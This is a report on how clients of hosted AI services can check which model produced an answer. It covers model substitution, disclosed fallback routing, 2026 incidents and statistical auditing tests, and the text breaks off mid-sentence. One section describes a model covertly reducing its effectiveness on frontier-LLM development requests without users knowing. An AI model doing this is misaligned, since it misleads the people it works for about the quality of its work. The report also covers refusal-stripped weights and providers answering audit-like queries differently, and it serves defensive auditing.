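# Verifying which model answered: what clients of machine-learning services can check, and what certification services require

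## What a client sees of the model behind a service

A hosted machine-learning model runs on a company's computers, and customers use it over the internet, usually paying per token (a word or a piece of one). The customer picks a model by name, sends a request and gets an answer, but generally has to trust that the named model produced it. Researchers have looked for ways to check this since at least 2019. Companies that build products on hosted models and scientists who publish measurements of them face the same problem.

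In this report, the client is whoever sends requests to a hosted model and relies on the answers. The provider is whoever runs the model and returns the answers, whether that is the model's developer, a cloud host or a reseller. An endpoint is one address at which one provider offers one named model. The claimed model is the one the provider advertises and bills for. The served model is the one that produced a given answer. Model substitution means answering some or all requests with a model other than the claimed one, without saying so.

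### The path of a request

In the simplest case, the client deals directly with the developer. The client's program sends the name of a model, the conversation so far, any standing instructions (the "system prompt") and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. Encryption protects the message in transit and lets the client confirm which company receives it, but not what that company then does with it.

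Many clients go through a reseller instead, for a lower price, an easier way to pay, or access from a country the developer does not serve. According to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such a "relay" decrypts the request, chooses an upstream service, forwards the request over a second encrypted connection and passes back an answer. The client can inspect that answer and its own account records, but usually not what the relay sent upstream. The client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute (Xie, Wu and colleagues, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026).

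The chain between client and model can be even longer. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of such traffic, lists gateways, logging components, third-party intermediaries and "middleware" that inserts default settings or policy text into the request. If something goes wrong along the way, the client may see the problem in the final response but be unable to tell who caused it.

A service returns a small set of data with each response. The reference page for OpenAI's *Chat*, a widely copied interface, lists the text of the answer, the reason the model stopped, a time stamp, counts of the tokens used and a field holding the model's name. Some responses also include log probabilities, which give the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token of the answer, along with the most likely alternatives. The page still describes a "system fingerprint", a code intended to help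 clients notice changes in the system running the model, but OpenAI has marked it as deprecated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no log probabilities.

### Why the response does not identify the model

The model name in a response is the weakest evidence of which model answered, because the service being checked writes it. A relay can put any string in that field, and it also controls the reported token counts.

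Asking the model what it is works little better. Cai and colleagues gave three models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, a system prompt telling them that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models then named themselves correctly much less often, though they occasionally contradicted the prompt. Even without the false prompt, they named at most a family and a developer. They answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time, so a client who suspects that the service is running a smaller model from the claimed family learns almost nothing by asking.

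Comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model seems more promising, but the answers can differ even when the service runs the advertised model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A client can often turn this randomness off by having the software always take the most probable token ("greedy decoding"). Two copies of one model should then, in principle, produce identical text, but when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the outputs never matched exactly.

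The likely reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling at that moment. The difference is usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text. These small shifts also show up in log probabilities. Cai and colleagues found that the same model gave different log probabilities on two types of Nvidia processor and with two common software packages. They still rate log probabilities as the strongest of the software signals. To use them, though, the client needs a reference copy of the claimed model, and the log probabilities also come from the provider.

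A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it. Without the provider's help, a client has to collect many answers and analyze them statistically.

### Substitution, and other things that look like it

If the answers do differ from what the claimed model should give, the difference could have several quite different causes, only some of which involve dishonesty.

In the simplest case, undisclosed substitution, the provider answers with a different model without telling the client. Cai and colleagues list the usual substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a variant with extra training, or a compressed copy. The definition applies whatever the motive, so it includes a provider that quietly reroutes requests because the right model is overloaded.

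Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8. Whether serving a quantised model counts as substitution depends on what the provider advertised. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers one model name through many providers, lets clients filter endpoints by precision, from 32 bits down to 4, and warns that quantised models may do worse on some prompts. The filter also accepts "unknown" as a value. If a client sets no filter, OpenRouter by default routes requests across all available providers, so two requests for the same model name may reach copies at different precisions even if no provider has lied.

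Disclosed routing sends a request to another model and tells the client. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of the documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes a current example. If a safety filter on the requested model declines a request, another Claude model can answer it, provided the developer has opted in. The response then carries the second model's name and a marker at the handover. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model. Those turns have no handover marker, so the switch shows only in the name field and an entry in the usage record. In Anthropic's consumer apps, switching is on by default, with a notice and a label on the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a broader version, in which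 any error from the chosen model can trigger a move to the client's next choice, and the client is charged at the rate of the model that answers. These arrangements are honest, but they rely on the same name field that a dishonest provider could fill in with any name.

In a silent update, the developer changes the model but keeps its name. The client may still be getting what the developer now sells under that name, but the answers no longer come from the model the client tested before the update.

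The last kind is a serving fault, in which the right weights are running but a wrong setting, a stale cached answer or a bug in the surrounding software spoils the output. A relay can also spoil the output by altering the client's instructions before passing them on.

All five can look alike to a client, who sees only that the answers are different or worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit of unofficial resellers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for "model provenance integrity", meaning that the model behind a service is the one advertised. They treat a gap in accuracy or safety behaviour only as evidence of a difference. If the answers also match the profile of a specific other model, they treat this as evidence of substitution, but not proof. Passing a test is limited evidence too, since the endpoint may have a different model behind it tomorrow.

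A fair test must also allow for authorised deployments, the settings (system prompt, sampling rule, precision, reasoning mode) under which the provider may honestly serve the claimed model. If the provider has not published which settings it authorises, the client cannot reliably tell a legitimate variation from a breach.

### What "the claimed model" can mean

When a model has open weights, anyone can download the file its developer published and compute a short fingerprint of it. The claim "This endpoint serves Llama-3-70B" can then mean that the provider loaded the file with that fingerprint. A quantised copy has a different fingerprint, so the claim also specifies the precision of the weights. The client can also get reference answers by running the file or paying somebody trustworthy to run it.

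Clients can check much less when a model's weights are closed. Only the developer has the file, so outside the company the model's name refers to whatever the developer chooses to run under it. A client of a reseller can at least compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint, as Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. A client of the developer has no such outside reference, and can hope to establish only that the model answering now is the one that answered last month or the one that an independent body examined. That is a weaker claim, but it is the useful one for many purposes. For example, a hospital that has tested a diagnostic model on its own cases needs the same model to keep answering, but does not need to see its weights.

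### What a provider gains by substituting

The temptation to misrepresent the model behind a service predates chatbots. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) discusses services that label images or text. Its examples include a supplier that promises a neural network with hundreds of layers but runs a much simpler classifier, and an intermediary that claims to use Google's language model BERT but uses a homemade one.

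A provider can increase its profit by substituting a cheaper model for the one it claims to run. Suppose, for illustration, that it charges $10 per million tokens, and that the claimed model costs $6 per million to run and the substitute costs $1. The provider earns $4 per million tokens if it always runs the claimed model and $9 if it always runs the substitute, though its clients may well notice a complete substitution. If it substitutes on only 10% of the traffic, its average cost falls to 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $1 = $5.50 and its profit rises to $4.50, which is 12.5% more than an honest provider earns. In general, substituting on a share *f* of the traffic adds 5*f* dollars of profit per million tokens.

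If a provider substitutes another model for one answer in ten, a client who examines a single answer has a one in ten chance of seeing a substitute, and may not recognise it. Cai and colleagues add that a provider could raise the share of genuine answers whenever incoming questions look like an audit. None of this is evidence that providers do so, and a provider with a reputation to lose has reasons to stay honest. But partial substitution is also profitable at full price, so a low price is not the only reason for suspicion.

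### Two complaints and two questions

In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a poster presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) write that clients of machine-learning services cannot verify that responses come from the right model. They also object that "Current certification services require outsourcing both training and inference". These services are third parties that vouch for a property of a model, such as its accuracy or its training data. To have a claim certified, the model's owner must let someone else train and run the model, and has to hand over things it may want to keep secret. The client then trusts the certifier in place of the provider.

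The second complaint looks too broad to describe every certifier. *Laminator*, the same group's full paper (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), describes a lighter arrangement at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The provider sends in a finished model, and the certifier computes some metrics and signs the result. The owner still hands over the model, but not the training run. The paper criticizes this arrangement because it covers only what the certifier can compute itself, which leaves out the contents of a confidential dataset, the training method, and whether a particular answer came from the model.

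The two complaints correspond to separate questions about which model answered and whether that model has the certified property. A provider may hold an accurate certificate for one model and answer with another. Or it may serve the claimed model while the developer has exaggerated the model's accuracy or misdescribed its training data. The poster accordingly treats the trainer and the service provider as separate, untrusted parties. A client who wants full assurance needs answers to both questions about the same model. A certificate that identifies the model only by a marketing name is not enough, because the weights can change while the name stays the same.

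### The tools for tying an answer to a model

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible, so a published hash identifies one exact set of weights, but it does not show that a provider has loaded them.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A provider can still sign a false model name, but this leaves a record that the client can use as evidence against the provider.

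A commitment is a published value that binds a provider to one model without revealing it. A common way to make one is to hash the weights together with a secret random number. The provider cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to, so the commitment is a fixed reference to a closed model, which a name is not.

Remote attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and data it loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The hardware hashes what it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key, and the client compares the hash with the value it expects. As Xie and colleagues stress, this proves which code ran, but not that the code is harmless; it also shifts the client's trust to the chip's maker. Property attestation, the remedy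 proposed in the poster, extends the idea to claims about a model, its training data or one of its answers.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. A provider could use one to show that a given answer came from running the model it committed to on a given request, and the client would not have to trust special hardware. The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

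## Reported cases of a different model answering

The public cases from 2026 range from a break-in to ordinary product policy. In nearly all of them, clients learned what had happened from the provider or a reseller, not from their own tests.

### An undisclosed swap at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, also hosts open-weight models, including V4.1 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced a copy of the model behind the V4.1 Flash endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The replacement answered requests for just over 53 hours, until 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

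The served model was an "abliterated" version of V4.1 Flash, meaning that somebody had altered the weights so that the model would stop refusing harmful requests. Such weights are publicly available. The intruder changed nothing else about the deployment. Prime Intellect tested the altered weights and found no change on two capability benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and τ-bench (tasks that require using tools). The original model refused 600 of 653 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, while the altered one refused only 3.

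Capability tests would therefore not have revealed the swap to a client, but a few harmful prompts would have. The original model answers about 2% of JailbreakBench prompts, and the altered one answers about 99%. If the prompts are independent, the original would answer three randomly chosen ones in a row about eight times in a million. The client would also have had to test during the 53 hours the swap lasted. A weekly check had about a 32% chance of falling within that period (53 hours out of 168), while a daily check would have done so at least twice. Prime Intellect refers to "a deployment" behind the endpoint, so other copies may have shared the traffic. If they did, some test prompts would have reached the genuine model.

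Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that the case became public through OpenRouter, which had been sending traffic to the endpoint. OpenRouter emailed the affected customers, and one of them posted the email, which attributed the swap to an attacker with administrative access. Prime Intellect published its own notice on 19 November. It had contacted all affected customers, and it advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs. They have to use their own records, because Prime Intellect does not log requests on its endpoints. Neither Prime Intellect nor Faisal explains how the intruder got in, how many requests the altered model answered, or how anyone first noticed the swap.

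Even a client who trusts a provider's honesty depends on its security. Prime Intellect, the provider in this case, was a victim, and until it discovered the swap it could have assured a client in good faith that the endpoint was serving V4.1 Flash. A digitally signed model name would have contained the same error.

### Rerouting that Anthropic announced

Anthropic's fallback system for filtered requests is the best-documented case of disclosed rerouting. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, automated checks blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity and biology, along with attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wanted a weaker model to handle the blocked requests. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, and that the fallback model can offer a malicious user less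 help.

The rules have changed since the launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and for a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the client never typed can cause a switch. Anthropic runs similar checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

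Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a developer who logs only the requested model will keep false records. If the response is streamed and the classifier blocks Fable before its first word, the stream begins with the fallback model's text, and no event marks the switch. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record at the end of each response to find out which model answered. In a program that runs several AI agents at once, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the fallback model, so one session can contain work by both models.

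*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The share of prompts passed to Opus 4.8 varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. If Opus 4.8 answers every prompt, the score measures only Opus 4.8, even if it is listed under Fable 5. At lower rates, the score combines results from both models, which testers can separate only with Anthropic's usage records.

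### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that acted without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the document describing a model's testing and safeguards, that the model would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness". After a public outcry, Anthropic apologized and told *Wired* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had made the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

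As Anthropic described the practice, clients who asked for Fable 5 got Fable 5 with its performance deliberately reduced, not a different model. A test that identified the weights perfectly would therefore have found nothing wrong. Clients could know that the practice existed, because Anthropic had published it, but they could not tell which of their answers it had affected. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a language model had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 for comparison, and could easily have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

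### Names that pass from one model to another

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that in four days it would start routing all requests for its V4 Pro model to the newer V4.1 Flash, at the newer model's lower price, until it released a V4.1 Pro. In an email to users, which lionkor (2026) posted online as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company wrote that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on every key metric, including performance, cost and speed.

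Some developers objected to the switch even if the new model was better on average. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collects their reactions from the forum Hacker News. One pointed out that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to test it on another model in live use. Another, who runs education software, has to repeat a content-safety review whenever the model changes, because each upgrade alters how closely the system follows its safety instructions.

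DeepSeek changed its plan and kept V4 Pro available after 14 September "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged, according to its *Change Log* (2026). The log lists this decision under the original date of 10 September and no longer contains the wording that The AI Downside quoted from it that day. However, DeepSeek's news announcement still describes the redirection as going ahead, as does TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A client who used these pages to check which model had answered a V4 Pro request on 15 September could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

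DeepSeek did redirect requests for its smaller model, V4 Flash. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to three models in less than five months: a preview version released in April, a retrained version that replaced it on 31 July, and, since 10 September, V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

DeepSeek changed the model behind an older name, `deepseek-chat`, even more often. The change log lists eleven new models or versions between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them only a week apart. The March 2025 update raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A paper that reports results for `deepseek-chat` without a date could refer to systems of very different ability.

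DeepSeek announced all these changes, so a client who reads the log can follow them. Following a name across providers is harder. The cloud host CloudBase uses `deepseek-v4-flash` for the April preview, which it planned to withdraw on 27 September, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model*. In mid-September, a client who sent this name to CloudBase should have reached the preview, while the same name sent to DeepSeek led to V4.1 Flash. Neither company had misdescribed its service, but a client comparing the two endpoints would have found a real difference and might well have suspected CloudBase of substitution.

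### Requests and labels that go astray

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos reported that some providers had suffered data compromises or appeared not to be following their own data policies. They had used canary tokens, planted strings or links that alert their owner when used. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the marketplace dropped three providers in response and, partly as a precaution, removed 125 endpoints from its "Zero Data Retention" category. OpenRouter is now examining network paths for signs that providers forward requests to third parties.

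These findings concern data handling. A provider that forwards a request may still return an answer from the right model, but it then relies on a third party, unknown to the client, to run that model. The Dragos research also shows that outsiders can uncover some hidden behaviour without a provider's cooperation. A canary token can reveal that a prompt reached someone who should not have had it, but it cannot identify the model that wrote the answer.

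In another case, outsiders applied the false label, rather than the server's operator or a model's developer. Security Arsenal retells an experiment with a decoy server that posed as a host for language models. Strangers found it by scanning the internet, relabelled it with the names of sought-after models, and added it to directories of free services. A real coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history, a list of files and the tools it could run on its user's machine. The operator did not use this access. The mislabelling came to light because the server was a trap, and a less scrupulous operator would have had no reason to report it.

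### What a model's name promises

An undated model name usually means the current version, so the provider is allowed to change the model it refers to. DeepSeek explicitly tells developers to use `deepseek-flash` for "the latest model". On 17 October 2026 it began serving a new version under that name. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, rose from 36.8 to 42.6, while the price stayed the same.

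A dated model name gives clients a stable version to test against, but only while the provider keeps that version available. CloudBase advised its clients to move to `deepseek-v4-flash-0731`, which refers to the July version. On 1 December 2025, DeepSeek offered an experimental model, V3.2-Speciale, at an address that included its time limit, ending in "expires_on_20251215".

The name field in a response is the provider's statement of which model produced that particular answer. If it differs from the name in the request, as after an Anthropic fallback, a developer should not treat the difference as an error and overwrite the returned name. A client should keep both names, the date, the provider and the usage record so that it can later hold the provider to its own account of what it served.

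### How the law might treat a misdescribed model

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) summarizes several legal arguments from the technology site MarkTechPost. One is that the US Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive business practices might cover a provider that discloses substitution or lower precision only deep in its documentation and chooses defaults that work against the user. On this view, it would also matter whether an ordinary client was likely to see the disclosure.

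Contract law may offer less help. Hosted models usually count as services, so the warranties that protect buyers of goods are hard to apply, and a client's rights depend more on the contract's wording. A client promised access to a named model "as updated from time to time" would have little ground to complain about an update.

商傳媒 also reports a concern that if a lawyer uses AI to produce a document and cannot establish which model, version and precision were involved, an opponent could challenge its authenticity in court under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) or section 63 of India's evidence act of 2023. This seems overstated for the American rule, which lists evidence about a process or system as one example of how to authenticate an item. A missing model version would weaken that kind of evidence, but the lawyer could still use other kinds. The proposed remedy is a hardware-signed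 statement with every response, giving the model's identifier, a hash of its weights, their precision and a hash of the system prompt. 商傳媒 cites no judgment or enforcement action for any of these arguments, so they remain predictions about how existing law would apply.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has good reason not to disclose it, and if its clients do not notice, the substitution will go unreported. The best-documented cases involve companies that publish change logs, help pages and security notices, so those companies look worse than competitors that publish nothing.

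Providers' notices about known incidents can be missing or hard to find. OpenRouter says some of the providers affected by the November data incidents have not published anything about them. Prime Intellect published a notice of its swap, but the page has a tag meant to keep it out of search results.

The same few reports could therefore come from a market where substitution is very rare or from one where it is routine. To estimate how common it is, somebody has to choose endpoints by a fixed rule and test all of them, including those nobody has complained about.

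## Controlled experiments with statistical tests of a service's answers

In a controlled experiment, researchers substitute one model for another themselves, so they know which model wrote each answer and can count how often a test is right. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it detects a real substitution. Neither number means much alone, since a test that flags every provider has perfect power.

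### The limit on any test

Suppose a provider swaps the model on a randomly chosen share ρ of requests, and a client sends *n* requests as a test. Each request reaches the claimed model with probability 1 − ρ, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

Even a perfect detector will miss a substitution if none of the answers the client receives come from the substitute model. If a provider swaps the model on 10% of requests, a client who sends 20 requests has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of receiving no substituted answers. If the provider swaps only 1%, a client who sends 200 requests still has a 13% chance of receiving none. To cut the risk of a miss to 5%, the client needs 29 requests at the 10% rate and 299 at the 1% rate.

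Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a matching bound for imperfect tests in *CertClaim*. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α, and the provider decides at random on each request, the test's power is at most α + 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

Both formulas assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to answer with a substitute model. If it substitutes only when its machines are busy, a client who tests at quiet hours will not detect the substitution, however many requests it sends. As with any test, a pass does not show which model will answer later requests.

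### Comparing two samples of answers

Real tests fall well short of the perfect detector, because they have to look for a pattern across many answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test. The client collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the claimed model, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The test assumes that both sets come from the same probability distribution (the "null hypothesis") and rejects this assumption if the sets differ by more than chance would explain.

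This requires a measure of how alike two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very simple one, the Hamming kernel, which lines up two answers and counts the positions where they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions *i* at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

If each word is one token, "The river runs north" and "The river flows north" score 3, because three words match, each in the same place. The measure is crude, since one extra word near the start shifts every later word out of position, but it is quick to compute and works with few samples.

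The test then combines these scores into the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two service answers) − 2 × (average k between a reference answer and a service answer)

Only answers to the same prompt count as a pair. If one model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero. If two models wrote them, answers tend to resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, which raises the MMD.

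To decide how large an MMD is suspicious, the client can pool all the answers, randomly split them into two new sets and recompute the MMD, repeating this many times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the client rejects the null hypothesis. With this threshold, the client will wrongly flag an honest provider in about 5% of tests.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues gave five models from the Llama and Mistral families short fragments of Wikipedia in five languages and had them continue the text for up to 50 tokens. They compared each 32-bit reference model with quantised copies and with copies that add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. Each test used 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt from each model, or about 250 answers per model. The test's median power, or probability of detecting an altered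 copy, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit reference.

Swaps of one whole model for another were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test distinguished every pair with 100% power except pairs within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This exception matters because a smaller model from the same family is a common substitute. Gao and colleagues also applied the test to commercial endpoints and flagged about a third of them.

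Cai and colleagues tried the same test under harder conditions, mixing answers from a full-precision model with answers from its 8-bit quantised copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, power fell to about 5%, no higher than the rate at which the test wrongly flags honest providers. On smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when the quantised copy produced every answer.

The result for smaller models is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the test did well against 8-bit copies. Cai and colleagues judged significance by shuffling, while Gao and colleagues mainly drew fresh samples from the reference model and warned that shuffling can reduce the test's power. But Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with both methods, so this difference in method may not fully explain the discrepancy.

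Two more familiar approaches, text classifiers and benchmarks, did no better at detecting quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores also changed little. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On the science questions of GPQA, the copy scored higher. A benchmark can expose a much weaker model, but if the temperature setting is undisclosed, the provider could attribute a low score to that instead.

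### Ranking one answer among many

A client who has the claimed model's weights can use the model's own probabilities to test the service's answers. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which Zhu, Ye and others proposed in 2025, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In the version Lu and colleagues ran, the tester sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts. For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 reference answers with the claimed model, then scores all 101 answers by the log probability the claimed model assigns to them.

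The test looks at where the service's answer falls in this ordering. If *a* of the *m* reference answers score lower and *b* tie with it, its rank is

r = (a + U × (b + 1)) / (m + 1)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the claimed model in the same way as the tester, its answer is simply one more draw from the same source, equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will tend to write text that the claimed model considers improbable, so its answers will bunch towards the low end. A standard statistic (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

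RUT never repeats a prompt, so its requests can look like normal traffic. Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a watchful provider might notice.

### Fingerprints from crafted queries and wrong answers

Other tests use questions designed to draw out differences between models. LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends eight crafted queries and feeds the responses to a pretrained model, which compares them with stored templates for known models. In Lu and colleagues' setup, the test rejects the provider's claim if some other model's template is closer to the responses than every template for the claimed model. This is better suited to detecting swaps between unrelated models than altered copies of the claimed model, because an altered copy's nearest template is usually the claimed model's own.

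*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on common facts, and on very obscure ones a single model's answers may vary. Between the two is a "knowledge boundary", where a model gives the same answer each time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. Because the test measures agreement with the claimed model and not accuracy, a repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer.

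Fang and colleagues measured this on four models. On questions near the boundary, a model repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On questions about common facts, other models matched the recorded answers 78% to 96% of the time, so those questions are of little use for telling the models apart.

To build a test, the auditor asks a trusted endpoint for the claimed model to propose facts with numerical answers. The auditor then asks that endpoint each question several times, with different wording and settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. Next, the auditor asks these questions once more and counts the answers that differ from the recorded ones. The auditor uses this count to compute p₀, an upper bound (at 99% confidence) on how often the model's answers change.

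The auditor then sends the questions to the suspect service. If *k* of its *n* usable answers disagree with the record, the test computes

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability p₀

This is the chance of seeing at least *k* disagreements from a model whose disagreement rate is p₀. If it is below 5%, the test reports a different model. Fang and colleagues used 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disagreed with itself on about three of them (1.3%). That puts p₀ at about 4.4%, so the test would flag a service that disagreed on 16 or more questions.

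Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial endpoints. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier, which gave 155 pairs. KBF detected all 155 and raised no false alarm in 16 tests of the genuine model. With so few tests, even a true false-alarm rate of 17% would produce no alarms one time in twenty. A second round, on an expanded set of models, added 28 tests with no false alarm. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, not counting the work of finding the questions.

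Partial substitution was much harder to detect. Fang and colleagues simulated two rounds of questions by replaying stored answers. To reach 95% power, the test needed between 15% and 34% of requests to be substituted when the substitute was a cheap model, and between 22% and 55% when it was a model of the same class, depending on the pair of models. The test would usually have missed a provider that substituted one request in ten.

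### False accusations of honest providers

All these tests compare the service with the claimed model running in a reference configuration, so an honest provider that has chosen other authorised settings will also differ from the reference. By late 2026, this problem had become the central dispute in the field.

Lu and colleagues studied services for coding agents, where the provider controls most of these settings. They ran one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that its published documentation or common practice allows, and applied six existing tests to it. Each test flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing, RUT and IRIS (which examines how a model generates random sequences) flagged it in every audit with reasoning switched off. KBF flagged it in 67.5% of audits under the developer's recommended reasoning preset.

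The figure for KBF and Fang and colleagues' earlier results on the same weakness can both be right, because the tests used different settings. Fang and colleagues ran five models in six configurations with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, and KBF raised no false alarms in 30 tests and caught all 60 substitutions. Those configurations used temperatures of at most 0.7 and did not include a change of reasoning mode, whereas the preset that caused problems had a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty on reusing words. KBF is therefore robust to the changes its designers tried, but not to every change a provider may make. In Lu and colleagues' tests, KBF also wrongly flagged the honest service every time for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it raised no false alarms on six of the other seven models.

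The two groups agree on the other tests. In Fang and colleagues' trials, Model Equality Testing raised 29 false alarms out of 30 and LLMmap raised 19.

### Why more queries make it worse

Collecting more answers to check a verdict makes a client more likely to falsely accuse a service of substituting the model when it has only changed the model's settings. Suppose the reference model answers yes to some question 50% of the time, and 55% of the time with a different system prompt. With 100 queries, chance moves the observed percentage by about 5 points, so the gap is easy to overlook. With 2,500 queries, chance moves it by only about 1 point, and a 5-point gap becomes overwhelming evidence of a difference, even though the system prompt caused it and the model is the same.

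Lu and colleagues prove in general that if a test can detect any given departure from its single reference once it has enough data, its chance of flagging an honest provider that uses a different configuration approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. They also observed this effect in their own measurements of a coding agent's behavior. When they compared six services for open-weight models against only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

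Lu and colleagues tried tolerating larger differences from the reference on Qwen3.5-27B and found that this could not work, because some honest changes alter an agent's behaviour more than some dishonest ones do. On a standardised scale, three honest configurations had median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 from the default. Three altered versions of the weights, including a 4-bit copy and one with its refusals removed, had distances of 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration also accepted all three altered versions.

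### Testing against a set of authorised deployments

Lu and colleagues propose to fix this by counting a provider as honest if it serves the claimed model through any deployment on an authorised list. The test rejects the provider's claim only if the evidence fits none of those deployments.

The tester first runs the claimed model in every deployment *g* on the list and records how it behaves. It then audits the service and computes a p-value, p_g, for each deployment. This is the probability that an honest service in that deployment would produce evidence at least as unusual as what the tester saw. The test rejects the claim at level α only if every p_g is at most α.

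It is easy to see why this protects honest providers. An honest service runs in some deployment on the list; call it g*. The test can accuse it only if p_g* is at most α, along with all the others, so

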